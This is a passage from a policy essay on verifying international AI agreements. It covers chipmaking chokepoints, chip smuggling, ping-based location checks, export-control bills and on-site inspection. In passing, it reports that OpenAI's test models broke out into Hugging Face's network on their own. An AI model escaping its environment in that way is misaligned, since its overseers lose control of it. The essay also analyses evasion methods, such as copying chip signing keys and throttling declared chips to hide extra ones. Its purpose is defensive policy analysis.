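Now suppose that the chips and the logs use the same signing system, and an intruder breaks it. The intruder can then falsify the reports from both layers, leaving only the inspectors, with their 50% detection rate. Engineers call this a correlated failure. Two layers with no common weakness would detect 75%, which is better than these three if the chance of such a break-in is more than one in three. A fourth layer that used the same signing system would add nothing after the break-in. A verifier should therefore check which layers a single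 theft, bribe or mathematical discovery could disable together before counting them.

### Where the analogy fails

After a break-in, a company can reset its passwords and restore its files from backups, but nobody can recall stolen model weights. Aumann and Lindell note that the prospect of arrest deters a bank robber less if he may keep the money. A state that copies a rival's model keeps it even if investigators later prove the theft. The higher of the two thresholds calculated above therefore applies, and the state's gain may be very large.

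A company also owns its network, so it can put one decision system in charge of every request and cut off a machine that misbehaves. Rose and colleagues caution that an organization can't impose its internal policies on outsiders, and they list subversion of the decision process as a threat to a zero-trust design. A domestic regulator has similar power over the firms it supervises. Rival states' networks have no common owner, and any government that ran the decision system could use it to cheat. Each state would have to reach its own verdict from shared evidence, and neither could simply disconnect the other.

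Constant suspicion is also hard to sustain. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) breaks the US military's zero trust program into 152 activities, 91 of them for the basic target level. The agency warned in 2021 that administrators may tire of always assuming a breach, and that the benefits shrink or vanish if they relax. Inspectors under a treaty would have to stay alert for decades, including long periods when they find nothing and legislators question the expense.

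The covert model fails completely against a government that doesn't mind discovery. Such a government may withdraw from the agreement and train openly, or it may expect the finished system to make it too powerful to punish. Sanctions on a government also can't deter an AI model that breaks out on its own, as OpenAI's test models did when they entered Hugging Face's network. In these cases detection is only a warning, and its value depends on how much time the other parties have to act.

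## Can control of chipmaking hold when digital secrets do not?

A government that doesn't mind getting caught still needs chips to train a frontier model. If it can't make enough of them and nobody will sell it more, its computing power stays limited, however good its hackers are. Chipmaking is a natural place to apply such a limit because it has several physical chokepoints, stages of production that few suppliers control and nobody can copy as a file.

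### How an AI chip is made

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and sends the design files to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects the pattern of one layer of circuitry onto it, washes away part of the coating, etches the pattern into the material underneath and adds new material on top. It repeats this for dozens of layers over about three months, and each layer must align with the one below to within a few nanometers.

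Lithography, the step that projects the pattern, largely determines how small the transistors can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of these, immersion scanners, have water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is about 14 times shorter. A laser turns tens of thousands of molten tin droplets per second into plasma, which gives off this light. Air and glass absorb it, so the machines have to direct it with mirrors in a vacuum.

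Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and Carl Zeiss in Germany makes their mirrors. Electron beams can also draw very fine patterns, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that they work point by point, which is far too slow for mass production.

A chipmaker without EUV can split one layer's pattern into several coarser ones and print them in turn with an immersion scanner, a technique called multipatterning. Every extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects. China's leading foundry, SMIC, uses this technique. According to the research group Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The process Taiwan's TSMC is using for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

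An AI chip also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies, which are individual pieces of silicon. A packaging plant then sets the HBM beside the dies that do the computing, on a base with thousands of fine wires, and one bad connection can ruin the whole package.

| Stage | Main suppliers | China's position in late 2026 |
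|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | A prototype with no reported chips |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | A large imported fleet and the first domestic machines |
| Advanced computing dies | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | SMIC, at about half of TSMC's density |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, about two generations behind |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Domestic firms that still have to master larger packages |

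### Why stolen files are not enough

A stolen design shows a thief what to print, but the thief still needs a factory that can print it with few mistakes. If fatal defects fall at random on a wafer, with an average of D per square centimeter, the share of dies of area A that have none is about

e^(−D × A).

Each computing die in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, covers about 6.65 square centimeters. If a mature factory has 0.05 fatal defects per square centimeter and a less experienced one has 0.2, then 72% of the first factory's dies would work but only 26% of the second's, even with the same design file. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, uses dies of about 4 square centimeters, which would raise the second factory's yield to 45%. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield.

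Engineers reduce defects by adjusting thousands of settings and waiting for the results. Much of what they learn applies only to their own machines and chemicals, so TSMC's settings would not work unchanged on SMIC's equipment. Some of this knowledge was never written down. The machines also need spare parts and regular visits from their manufacturers' technicians.

Even an excellent machine may fail to find buyers. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer who describes 30 years in the field, considers Nikon's immersion scanners as good as ASML's but says Nikon still can't get them into advanced factories. A newcomer that had copied everything would face the same difficulty, although a government can order its own chipmakers to buy from the newcomer.

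### China's EUV machine

China's EUV program tests these arguments. In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had assembled a working prototype early that year. According to TrendForce's summary, *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025), former ASML engineers working under aliases reverse-engineered the company's machines. They used parts from older ASML systems and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. China had recruited overseas experts since 2019 with signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000, and Huawei coordinated thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes.

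The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The main obstacle was the optics, because the team could not get mirrors as precise as Zeiss's.

Reuters' sources said the project would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. TrendForce describes recruitment and second-hand parts but does not mention hacking. Hackers may have helped too, but better network security at ASML would not have stopped engineers from changing employers. Even with these people and parts, the project took about six years to build a machine that couldn't yet make a chip.

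The prototype does not seem to have passed that stage since. In *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, James (2026) wrote in August that it had still produced no chips. In October the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, but WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) gives no timetable.

That month a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production. The light sources in ASML's machines produce several hundred watts. Other things being equal, a 15-watt source takes 20 times as long as a 300-watt one to expose a wafer. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that a scanner needs optics as well as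 a light source.

CSIS advises caution about such announcements, since Chinese firms and local governments exaggerate their progress to win funding and recognition. That is a good reason to doubt the start-up's claim that 90% of its parts are domestic, but less reason to doubt the prototype Reuters reported, because the project's managers tried to keep it secret.

China has made more progress with immersion scanners. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relays a July report that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun mass-producing them, with the first due this year at SMIC and two other chipmakers. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. That forecast now looks too slow, but it isn't clearly wrong. James puts Chinese production at five machines a year, against ASML's 130. @lithos_graphein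 estimates that China runs about 350 imported immersion scanners, which would take about 70 years to replace at that rate.

In June 2026 there was also a scare that a finished EUV machine had reached China. *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China* (Chen, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration had confronted ASML with concerns about one of its most advanced machines. ASML categorically denied shipping China any EUV system, or any component designed specifically for one. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) reports that some industry observers ridiculed the idea because an EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in large cargo planes, and needs lengthy installation, calibration and servicing.

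I know of no public evidence that a machine arrived. ASML's denial covers only its own shipments, so it does not rule out parts bought second-hand, reportedly the source of some of the prototype's components. A single smuggled machine would be more useful to China to copy than to make chips with.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would extend US restrictions to older machines, namely immersion DUV scanners, and to the servicing of equipment already in China. It has not become law. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it to the annual defense bill, an endorsement described as significant in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach it, and that Congress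 has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

The bill would give allies 150 days to bring their export rules into line. If they didn't, Washington could act alone. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) explains that Washington would claim authority over foreign machines because they contain American parts, software or technology. Negotiators have replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that ASML get US permission.

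IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and economic risks. IO+'s earlier article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), reported that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in December, and the EU's trade commissioner said that allies must agree on controls instead of having them imposed. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reports both statements in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). For the opposing view, it quotes Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who said in April that China couldn't make its own chips without these tools and probably wouldn't be able to for years.

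The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also supports strict controls. It argues that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If that is right, a generous export license for finished chips could undo years of restrictions on chipmaking machines. The article also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei.

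The most interesting objection comes from @lithos_graphein, who favors controls but thinks this one would help China. While ASML services the 350 scanners, their owners have good reason to keep them running rather than take them apart. If ASML had to leave, a Chinese toolmaker would take over the servicing and could study the machines part by part. It would also get the scanners' operating data, which even the factories that own them can't see. @lithos_graphein believes that ASML relies on this data to improve each generation of scanners and that China could use it to build a rival.

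Without service, though, the scanners would gradually break down, and China would lose production while it learned to repair them. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. China's effort also began well before the recent controls, so relaxing them would probably not end it. CSIS traces the effort to a national plan that named lithography a strategic technology. Stopping new sales while licensing routine servicing looks better. It limits the size of the fleet and leaves the owners dependent on servicing that Washington could withdraw. Visiting technicians can also see which machines are still where they should be, without relying on anyone's computer records. The softened bill allows this policy but doesn't require it, since Washington could refuse every license.

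### Finding factories and measuring the gap

Export controls work better if governments can see when a country is building new chip factories (fabs). A large fab takes years to build and needs a large cleanroom, water treatment, tanks of industrial gas and a steady power supply that can exceed 100 megawatts. Satellites can photograph most of this from the first day of construction.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) illustrates what images can reveal about a data center. It follows a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began clearing land. By June 2025, colored streaks over the cooling towers showed that the fans were turning, so the analysts judged the first building operational. In March 2026 they saw vapor above that building but none above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked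 outside.

Ansari cites proposals to monitor a fab's electricity use to confirm that it has shut down, and to use infrared images to find undeclared data centers by their heat. Heat and power use would show whether a fab is running, but not whether it makes AI chips or phone chips.

Equipment orders can help show who is building advanced fabs. Such a fab needs particular scanners, etching tools and chemicals, and the few companies that sell them know who bought what. An intruder could alter a supplier's database to hide a sale, but he would also have to account for the missing machines, payments and technicians' visits. This check gets weaker as China buys more of its equipment at home, because foreign governments can't see those orders.

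A secret research project can make progress unnoticed. China completed its EUV prototype in early 2025, and the public did not learn of it until that December. Mass production would be hard to conceal for long, because a fab is much harder to hide than a laboratory.

As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger data center had computing power equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and used 170 megawatts. The site is one of the largest in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put its computing power at roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which implies about 1.2 million H100 equivalents there. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028.

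The gap in production is similar. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's full-year output would fill only about three quarters of Colossus 2. Even that output depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The comparison uses the chips' rated speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

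China may still be able to train powerful models despite a large gap. At the chip speed assumed earlier, Horinger's 81,000 H100 equivalents would reach the EU's threshold in less than four days. Control of chipmaking can stop a country from matching the leader's scale or running as many copies of a model, but it can't keep a country with this much hardware below a fixed level of capability.

### What hackers could change

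Hackers can steal chip designs, machine drawings, control software and factory settings. AI could make these more useful by filling gaps in the drawings, writing replacement software and simulating how a part should behave. It would help less with polishing a mirror or expanding the supply of pure chemicals. Manufacturing experiments also remain slow. If a batch of wafers takes three months, a factory can complete only about four full rounds of experiments a year, although it can test many settings in each round and check some steps earlier.

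I think immersion scanners are more exposed to theft than EUV machines. China already has hundreds of them, so a thief could compare ASML's files with a real machine and test a copied part inside it. For EUV, the same thief would have files and some older parts but no complete machine. If @lithos_graphein is right about the value of the scanners' operating data, hackers are also likely to target it, so it could be lost through hacking as well as by denying ASML's technicians access.

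Attackers could also sabotage the fabs. In 2018 a variant of the WannaCry malware spread through TSMC's fabs and stopped some production for about three days. A careful intruder might make small changes to temperatures or exposure times that lower yields without an obvious cause. Tests of the finished chips would eventually reveal the problem, but by then the fab could have months of damaged wafers in progress.

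Sabotage would have to prevent about 96% of Nvidia's 2026 production to bring it down to Huawei's. A complete halt for one month removes about 8% of a year's output. Still, concentrated supply makes each successful attack more harmful, and countries that rely on a few fabs in Taiwan have more to lose than a country they have already cut off from that supply. Building spare capacity elsewhere reduces this danger but gives regulators more sites to watch.

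### How long the chokepoint may last

Epoch AI doesn't expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030, and thinks memory will limit Huawei before then. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying 11 by 9 gives a gap of about 100 times, so with only Chinese memory Huawei would still produce about 1% of Nvidia's computing power in 2028. If it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as its domestic supply, it would reach about 11%.

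In the longer term, Huawei hopes to stack layers of computing circuits vertically, which would pack in more transistors without finer printing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first AI chip of this kind in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

Forecasts about Chinese lithography have erred in both directions. CSIS notes that rumors of domestic breakthroughs have circulated for years and proved false, while the prototype Reuters reported and the new immersion scanners came earlier than many analysts expected. Most forecasts also rely on how long human engineers have taken, and AI may shorten parts of that work. China might print its first EUV chips around 2030, but making them in large numbers would require many reliable machines, so the EUV chokepoint will probably still matter in the early 2030s. Foreign control of immersion lithography and memory is likely to end sooner.

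Ansari warns that this leaves little time to use concentrated manufacturing for anything more ambitious than export controls. Foreign governments can require new monitoring features in AI chips only while a few companies within their reach make nearly all of the chips. If work started in January 2027, such features would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, based on the development and deployment times Ansari cites. By then China may be making enough of its own chips to ignore the requirements.

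## Can regulators keep track of AI chips after sale?

Control of chip factories doesn't stop middlemen from reselling finished chips. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

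Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to 1.1 million. Many were newer models, so together they had the computing power of about 660,000 H100s. That was roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and three quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

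### Where the number comes from

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI made two estimates, one from evidence of diverted exports and one from sales in China. For the first, it started with the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 157,000 in total. It reduced this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000). The median estimates were 530,000 H100 equivalents from the export evidence and 700,000 from sales in China.

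The two results agree fairly well, but both have very wide ranges. The first depends mostly on the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80%, which could change the result eightfold.

Two alleged schemes account for more than four fifths of the 157,000 chips. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. That company couldn't store or use so many servers, and prosecutors allege that brokers forwarded most of them to China.

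The other scheme involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs (graphics processors, the usual kind of AI chip), but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. The allegation that the missing 50,000 went to China comes from journalists, not a court, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did. In the much smaller Hao Global case, a plea deal indicates that 1,776 chips reached China.

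The way companies sell AI chips makes smuggling easier. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told Tavenner (2026) in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and that smugglers can exploit any of these sales.

### Measuring distance with a ping

Ping-based location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel. It works in four steps:

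1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key, which tells it which chip replied.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

The formula is

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

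Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A radio link could be faster, because signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use that speed instead. The limit would then be 600 kilometers, which still rules out mainland China.

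Slow processing and indirect cable routes can only make a chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply therefore shows that whatever signed it is nearby, while a slow one may only mean a bad connection. A regulator can narrow down the area by timing replies to several servers.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as harder to fake than GPS, though less precise. It estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighboring data centers. The method also can't show whether a Chinese company is renting the chip over the internet.

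### What happens after a breach

The method relies on the chip's key, its firmware and the servers, but the key matters most. Suppose a smuggler sends a chip to Shenzhen and leaves a small computer in Singapore to answer for it. The computer has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the chip to sign it, and the delay reveals that the chip has moved. But if the computer has a copy of the key, it can sign the challenges itself without that delay, and the chip appears to still be in Singapore.

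Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip, which every smuggler has, may be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks in its hardware instead. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

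If every chip has its own key, a thief must extract each key separately. Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, and smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a markup of roughly $16,000 to $31,000. If extraction costs a few thousand dollars per chip, smuggling will still be profitable. A thief who has the manufacturer's master key or can break the signature algorithm avoids that cost.

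The harm from a firmware breach depends on whether the firmware can read the chip's private key. If it can, altered firmware can send the smuggler a copy. If separate circuitry holds the key and returns only signatures, signing still has to happen wherever the chip is, so the delay remains.

An intruder in the server can change the recorded times. He can also learn the random numbers in advance. The smuggled chip can then sign them early, and a computer near the server can send the signatures when the challenges arrive. A regulator can make this harder by using several servers with separate operators and software.

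### Checks that don't need the chip's word

A comparison of Megaspeed's import total with the count at its sites revealed that chips were missing, without requiring signed messages from the chips. A chip registry would make this comparison routine by recording each chip's serial number at the factory and every later sale. Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips from manufacture over searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may be able to spread a training run over many sites.

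The factory, the regulator and the buyer's government should each keep a copy of the registry. The registry also needs regular physical checks, which can be small. If an owner has secretly sold 10% of its chips, an inspector who asks to see 30 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 96% chance of picking at least one that is gone. With a week's notice, though, the owner could buy some back or borrow chips from a partner and relabel them. A short-notice visit leaves less time for that, and simultaneous visits to several sites prevent owners from showing the same chips twice.

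Trade records help the regulator decide whom to visit. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to trace three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. To hide such a route, a smuggler would have to falsify records, many of them created for tax or procurement, in several countries. But trade records appear late, shippers can mislabel goods, and a government can stop publishing the records.

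Regulators can also learn about restricted chip sales from the people involved. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and sellers need customers, so journalists have found dozens of sellers and asked about prices and volumes. US officials also receive tips from companies in the trade. Reason's *Free Trade* (2025), citing Reuters, describes how officials have hidden trackers in some high-risk shipments. A tracker doesn't depend on the chip's key, but it stops helping once a smuggler finds it.

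### CSET's comparison of costs

CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared methods of locating chips. As Tavenner explains, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Mailed-in chips, video inspections, inventory software, GPS and methods that infer location from network connections all failed the security criterion, and some failed others too.

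The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and detection rates, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. CSET therefore prefers pings and treats inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads. It expects tracking to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it's impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter.

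Cheap key theft could erase the advantage of pings over inspections. If pings normally find ten times as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections do, they lose that advantage once smugglers can copy the keys of more than 90% of the chips they divert. A small reseller seems unlikely to manage that for now. A state that wants tens of thousands of chips could afford a laboratory to extract keys, and it would have plenty of chips to practice on.

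### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory for American AI chips abroad. Like the MATCH Act, it is set to become part of the annual defense bill. Faisal reported on December 4 that the package could come out within days, so details may still change. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, set out a version for the House in June. It covers data-center chips and lets the Commerce Department accept any of these methods:

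- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another entity Commerce considers reliable, that it still controls all the chips
- ping-based location verification
- another method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

| Deadline in the June text | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Commerce recommends methods to Congress |
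| 270 days | Commerce proposes regulations |
| 1 year | Final rule; exported chips need a tracking method |
| 2 years | Commerce assesses stronger methods |
| Up to 2 years after that assessment | Commerce may require the stronger methods |

If the bill becomes law at the end of 2026, basic tracking may not be compulsory until the end of 2027, and stronger methods may have to wait until the end of 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days for the first step. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, adds that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so owners might have time to prepare. The June text still says "periodic", but Commerce could require unannounced visits in its rule, and probably should, because scheduled audits mainly catch careless owners.

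A less visible change, to companies' reporting duty, may matter more. The March version that Rehman quotes requires companies to tell Commerce when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Under the June text, the final rule only "may include" that duty. If the rule omits it, a chip could stop responding to checks and Commerce might never find out. The chip registry is optional in both versions.

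Industry groups have opposed the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a letter in which they called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility review first. Nvidia worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its products. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks would give hackers new vulnerabilities to exploit. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that ping software would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the models or data on it.

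The security objection is stronger if attackers usually win, because every exported chip would run the same new code. But it applies only to some of the permitted methods, since counting chips by hand adds no code. The June text also says it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, though that statement does not forbid one.

The claim that chips can't be tracked looks doubtful. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't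 respond to the magazine's questions.

Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, but it did not say when the requirement would start. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is less than 2% of the AI chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. The tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, so they leave out the H100s that smugglers have taken to China in large numbers.

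### Tracking with stolen keys

If smugglers can steal keys, a correct reply no longer shows where a chip is. Missing or slow replies are still worth investigating, because a smuggler who hasn't copied the key can't avoid them. Regulators should use pings to find suspicious chips and never to clear an owner. They also shouldn't treat on-time replies from a country's chips as grounds for relaxing export rules for that country. The June text includes a request that Commerce consider relaxing rules on that basis.

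The strongest combination is a factory registry with several copies, random physical checks at short notice, and trade data and tips to guide some of the visits. Inspectors should also visit chips that respond normally to remote checks. If a chip appears to respond from Singapore but inspectors can't find it there, someone has probably stolen its key as well as smuggled the chip. Inspectors can then stop trusting similar chips until they know how the thief got the key.

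Such a system would detect within months that large numbers of chips were missing, but it wouldn't recover them. It also depends on governments letting inspectors in, and it can't track the hundreds of thousands of chips already inside China or the ones Huawei makes there.

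## What can inspectors on site establish?

Inspectors could count the chips that American registries can't track, but only if China let them into its data centers. A treaty could require each government to declare its data centers and the chips in them, then let the other side or an international agency visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects nuclear plants this way.

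### Inside a declared data center

Suppose a government, the host, declares a site with 50,000 chips in 6,250 servers of eight chips each. Inspectors could begin by comparing the building with its plans. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants, sometimes during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests similar checks for data centers. Inspectors can take their own measurements of the rooms and follow each power cable and cooling pipe to its end. This is easier before the walls are closed up, so existing data centers are harder to check than those still being built.

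Inspectors next have to count the chips. An export regulator looks for missing chips, so it can pick serial numbers from the owner's list and ask to see them. A treaty inspector also has to look for undeclared chips, which a sample drawn from the host's list will never include. Inspectors should therefore choose positions on the floor at random, open the servers there and check whether the list includes them. If 2% of the servers are undeclared, which would mean about 1,000 hidden chips, checking 150 random positions gives a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared server.

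The host's management software could list every chip's identifier within minutes, but the host could program it to list only the identifiers already declared. Inspectors therefore need to read the identifiers on the hardware with their own equipment. Even then, the host may have copied a declared chip's label onto an undeclared chip, so inspectors should record every identifier they read and check for duplicates.

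A count is only valid for the day of the visit. To cover the time between visits, Scher and Thiergart propose cameras aimed at the chips and joint monitoring of the doors through which equipment passes, which they think governments could set up within two years. A host could edit or fabricate footage from a data center's existing security cameras, so inspectors would have to install their own and protect them with seals that reveal tampering. The host could also falsify badge records, whereas an inspector at the loading dock can see whether a truck is delivering servers. Inspectors could still use the badge records to decide whom to interview.

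| Step | What it can establish | Where the host's computers could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compare building with plans | No hidden rooms, cables or pipes in the areas checked | Hardly at all, if inspectors take their own measurements |
| Count chips and read identifiers | How much hardware is there that day | Management software that lists the chips |
| Measure power | Roughly how much hardware is running | The building's own meters and records of past work |
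| Review cameras | Whether anyone has moved or opened equipment | Footage from the host's own system |
| Record entries | Who and what came through the doors | Badge and delivery databases |

### How many chips could a power meter miss?

Running chips need electricity, and nearly all of it turns into heat. In power accounting, inspectors compare the site's actual power draw with the amount the declared chips should need, to look for hardware they missed in the count.

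Assume that each chip at the example site needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. The 50,000 chips then draw 70 megawatts. The number of similar chips that could hide within the measurement error is

hidden chips = total power × error ÷ power per chip.

The last column below shows how long the hidden chips would take to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, at the speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier.

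| Error | Unexplained power | Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 MW | 500 | 19 months |
| 3% | 2.1 MW | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 10% | 7 MW | 5,000 | 2 months |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gave about 10²⁵ operations as the training compute of the strongest models at the time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two years from now 500 hidden chips could do what takes 4,500 today.

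A good electricity meter is accurate to within 1%, but it is much harder to predict how much power the declared chips should draw. Their consumption depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the wear on the hardware. Baker and colleagues mention that when Meta trained its Llama 3 models, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. An error of several percent therefore seems more realistic than 1% for a whole site.

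The host can also free up power for hidden chips by slowing the declared ones. A chip's power use rises faster than its speed, so a small slowdown cuts power by a larger percentage. Suppose that running 10% slower cuts power by 20%. The host could slow all 50,000 declared chips and run another 12,500 at the same reduced speed, and the site would still draw exactly 70 megawatts. The declared work would take 11% longer than it should, which is one of the warning signs that Baker and colleagues list. But inspectors can notice the delay only if they know what the declared chips were doing, and they get that information from the host.

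Inspectors can measure the chips' power use more accurately by metering smaller units. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole data center, but inspectors then have to estimate and subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. A meter on every rack avoids some of this estimation. Measuring each chip would be more precise still, but might require thousands of new devices and changes to the servers.

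A hidden cable or an unmetered generator could bypass all of these meters. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the readings against the cooling system and the heat it gives off. If water carries away all 70 megawatts and warms by 10°C, about 1.7 tonnes of it must flow through the system every second. Inspectors can check this with their own flow meter and thermometers. Anyone hiding 12,500 chips therefore has to conceal their power supply and cooling, and keep the chips themselves away from the people counting servers.

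### Why the amount is easier to check than the use

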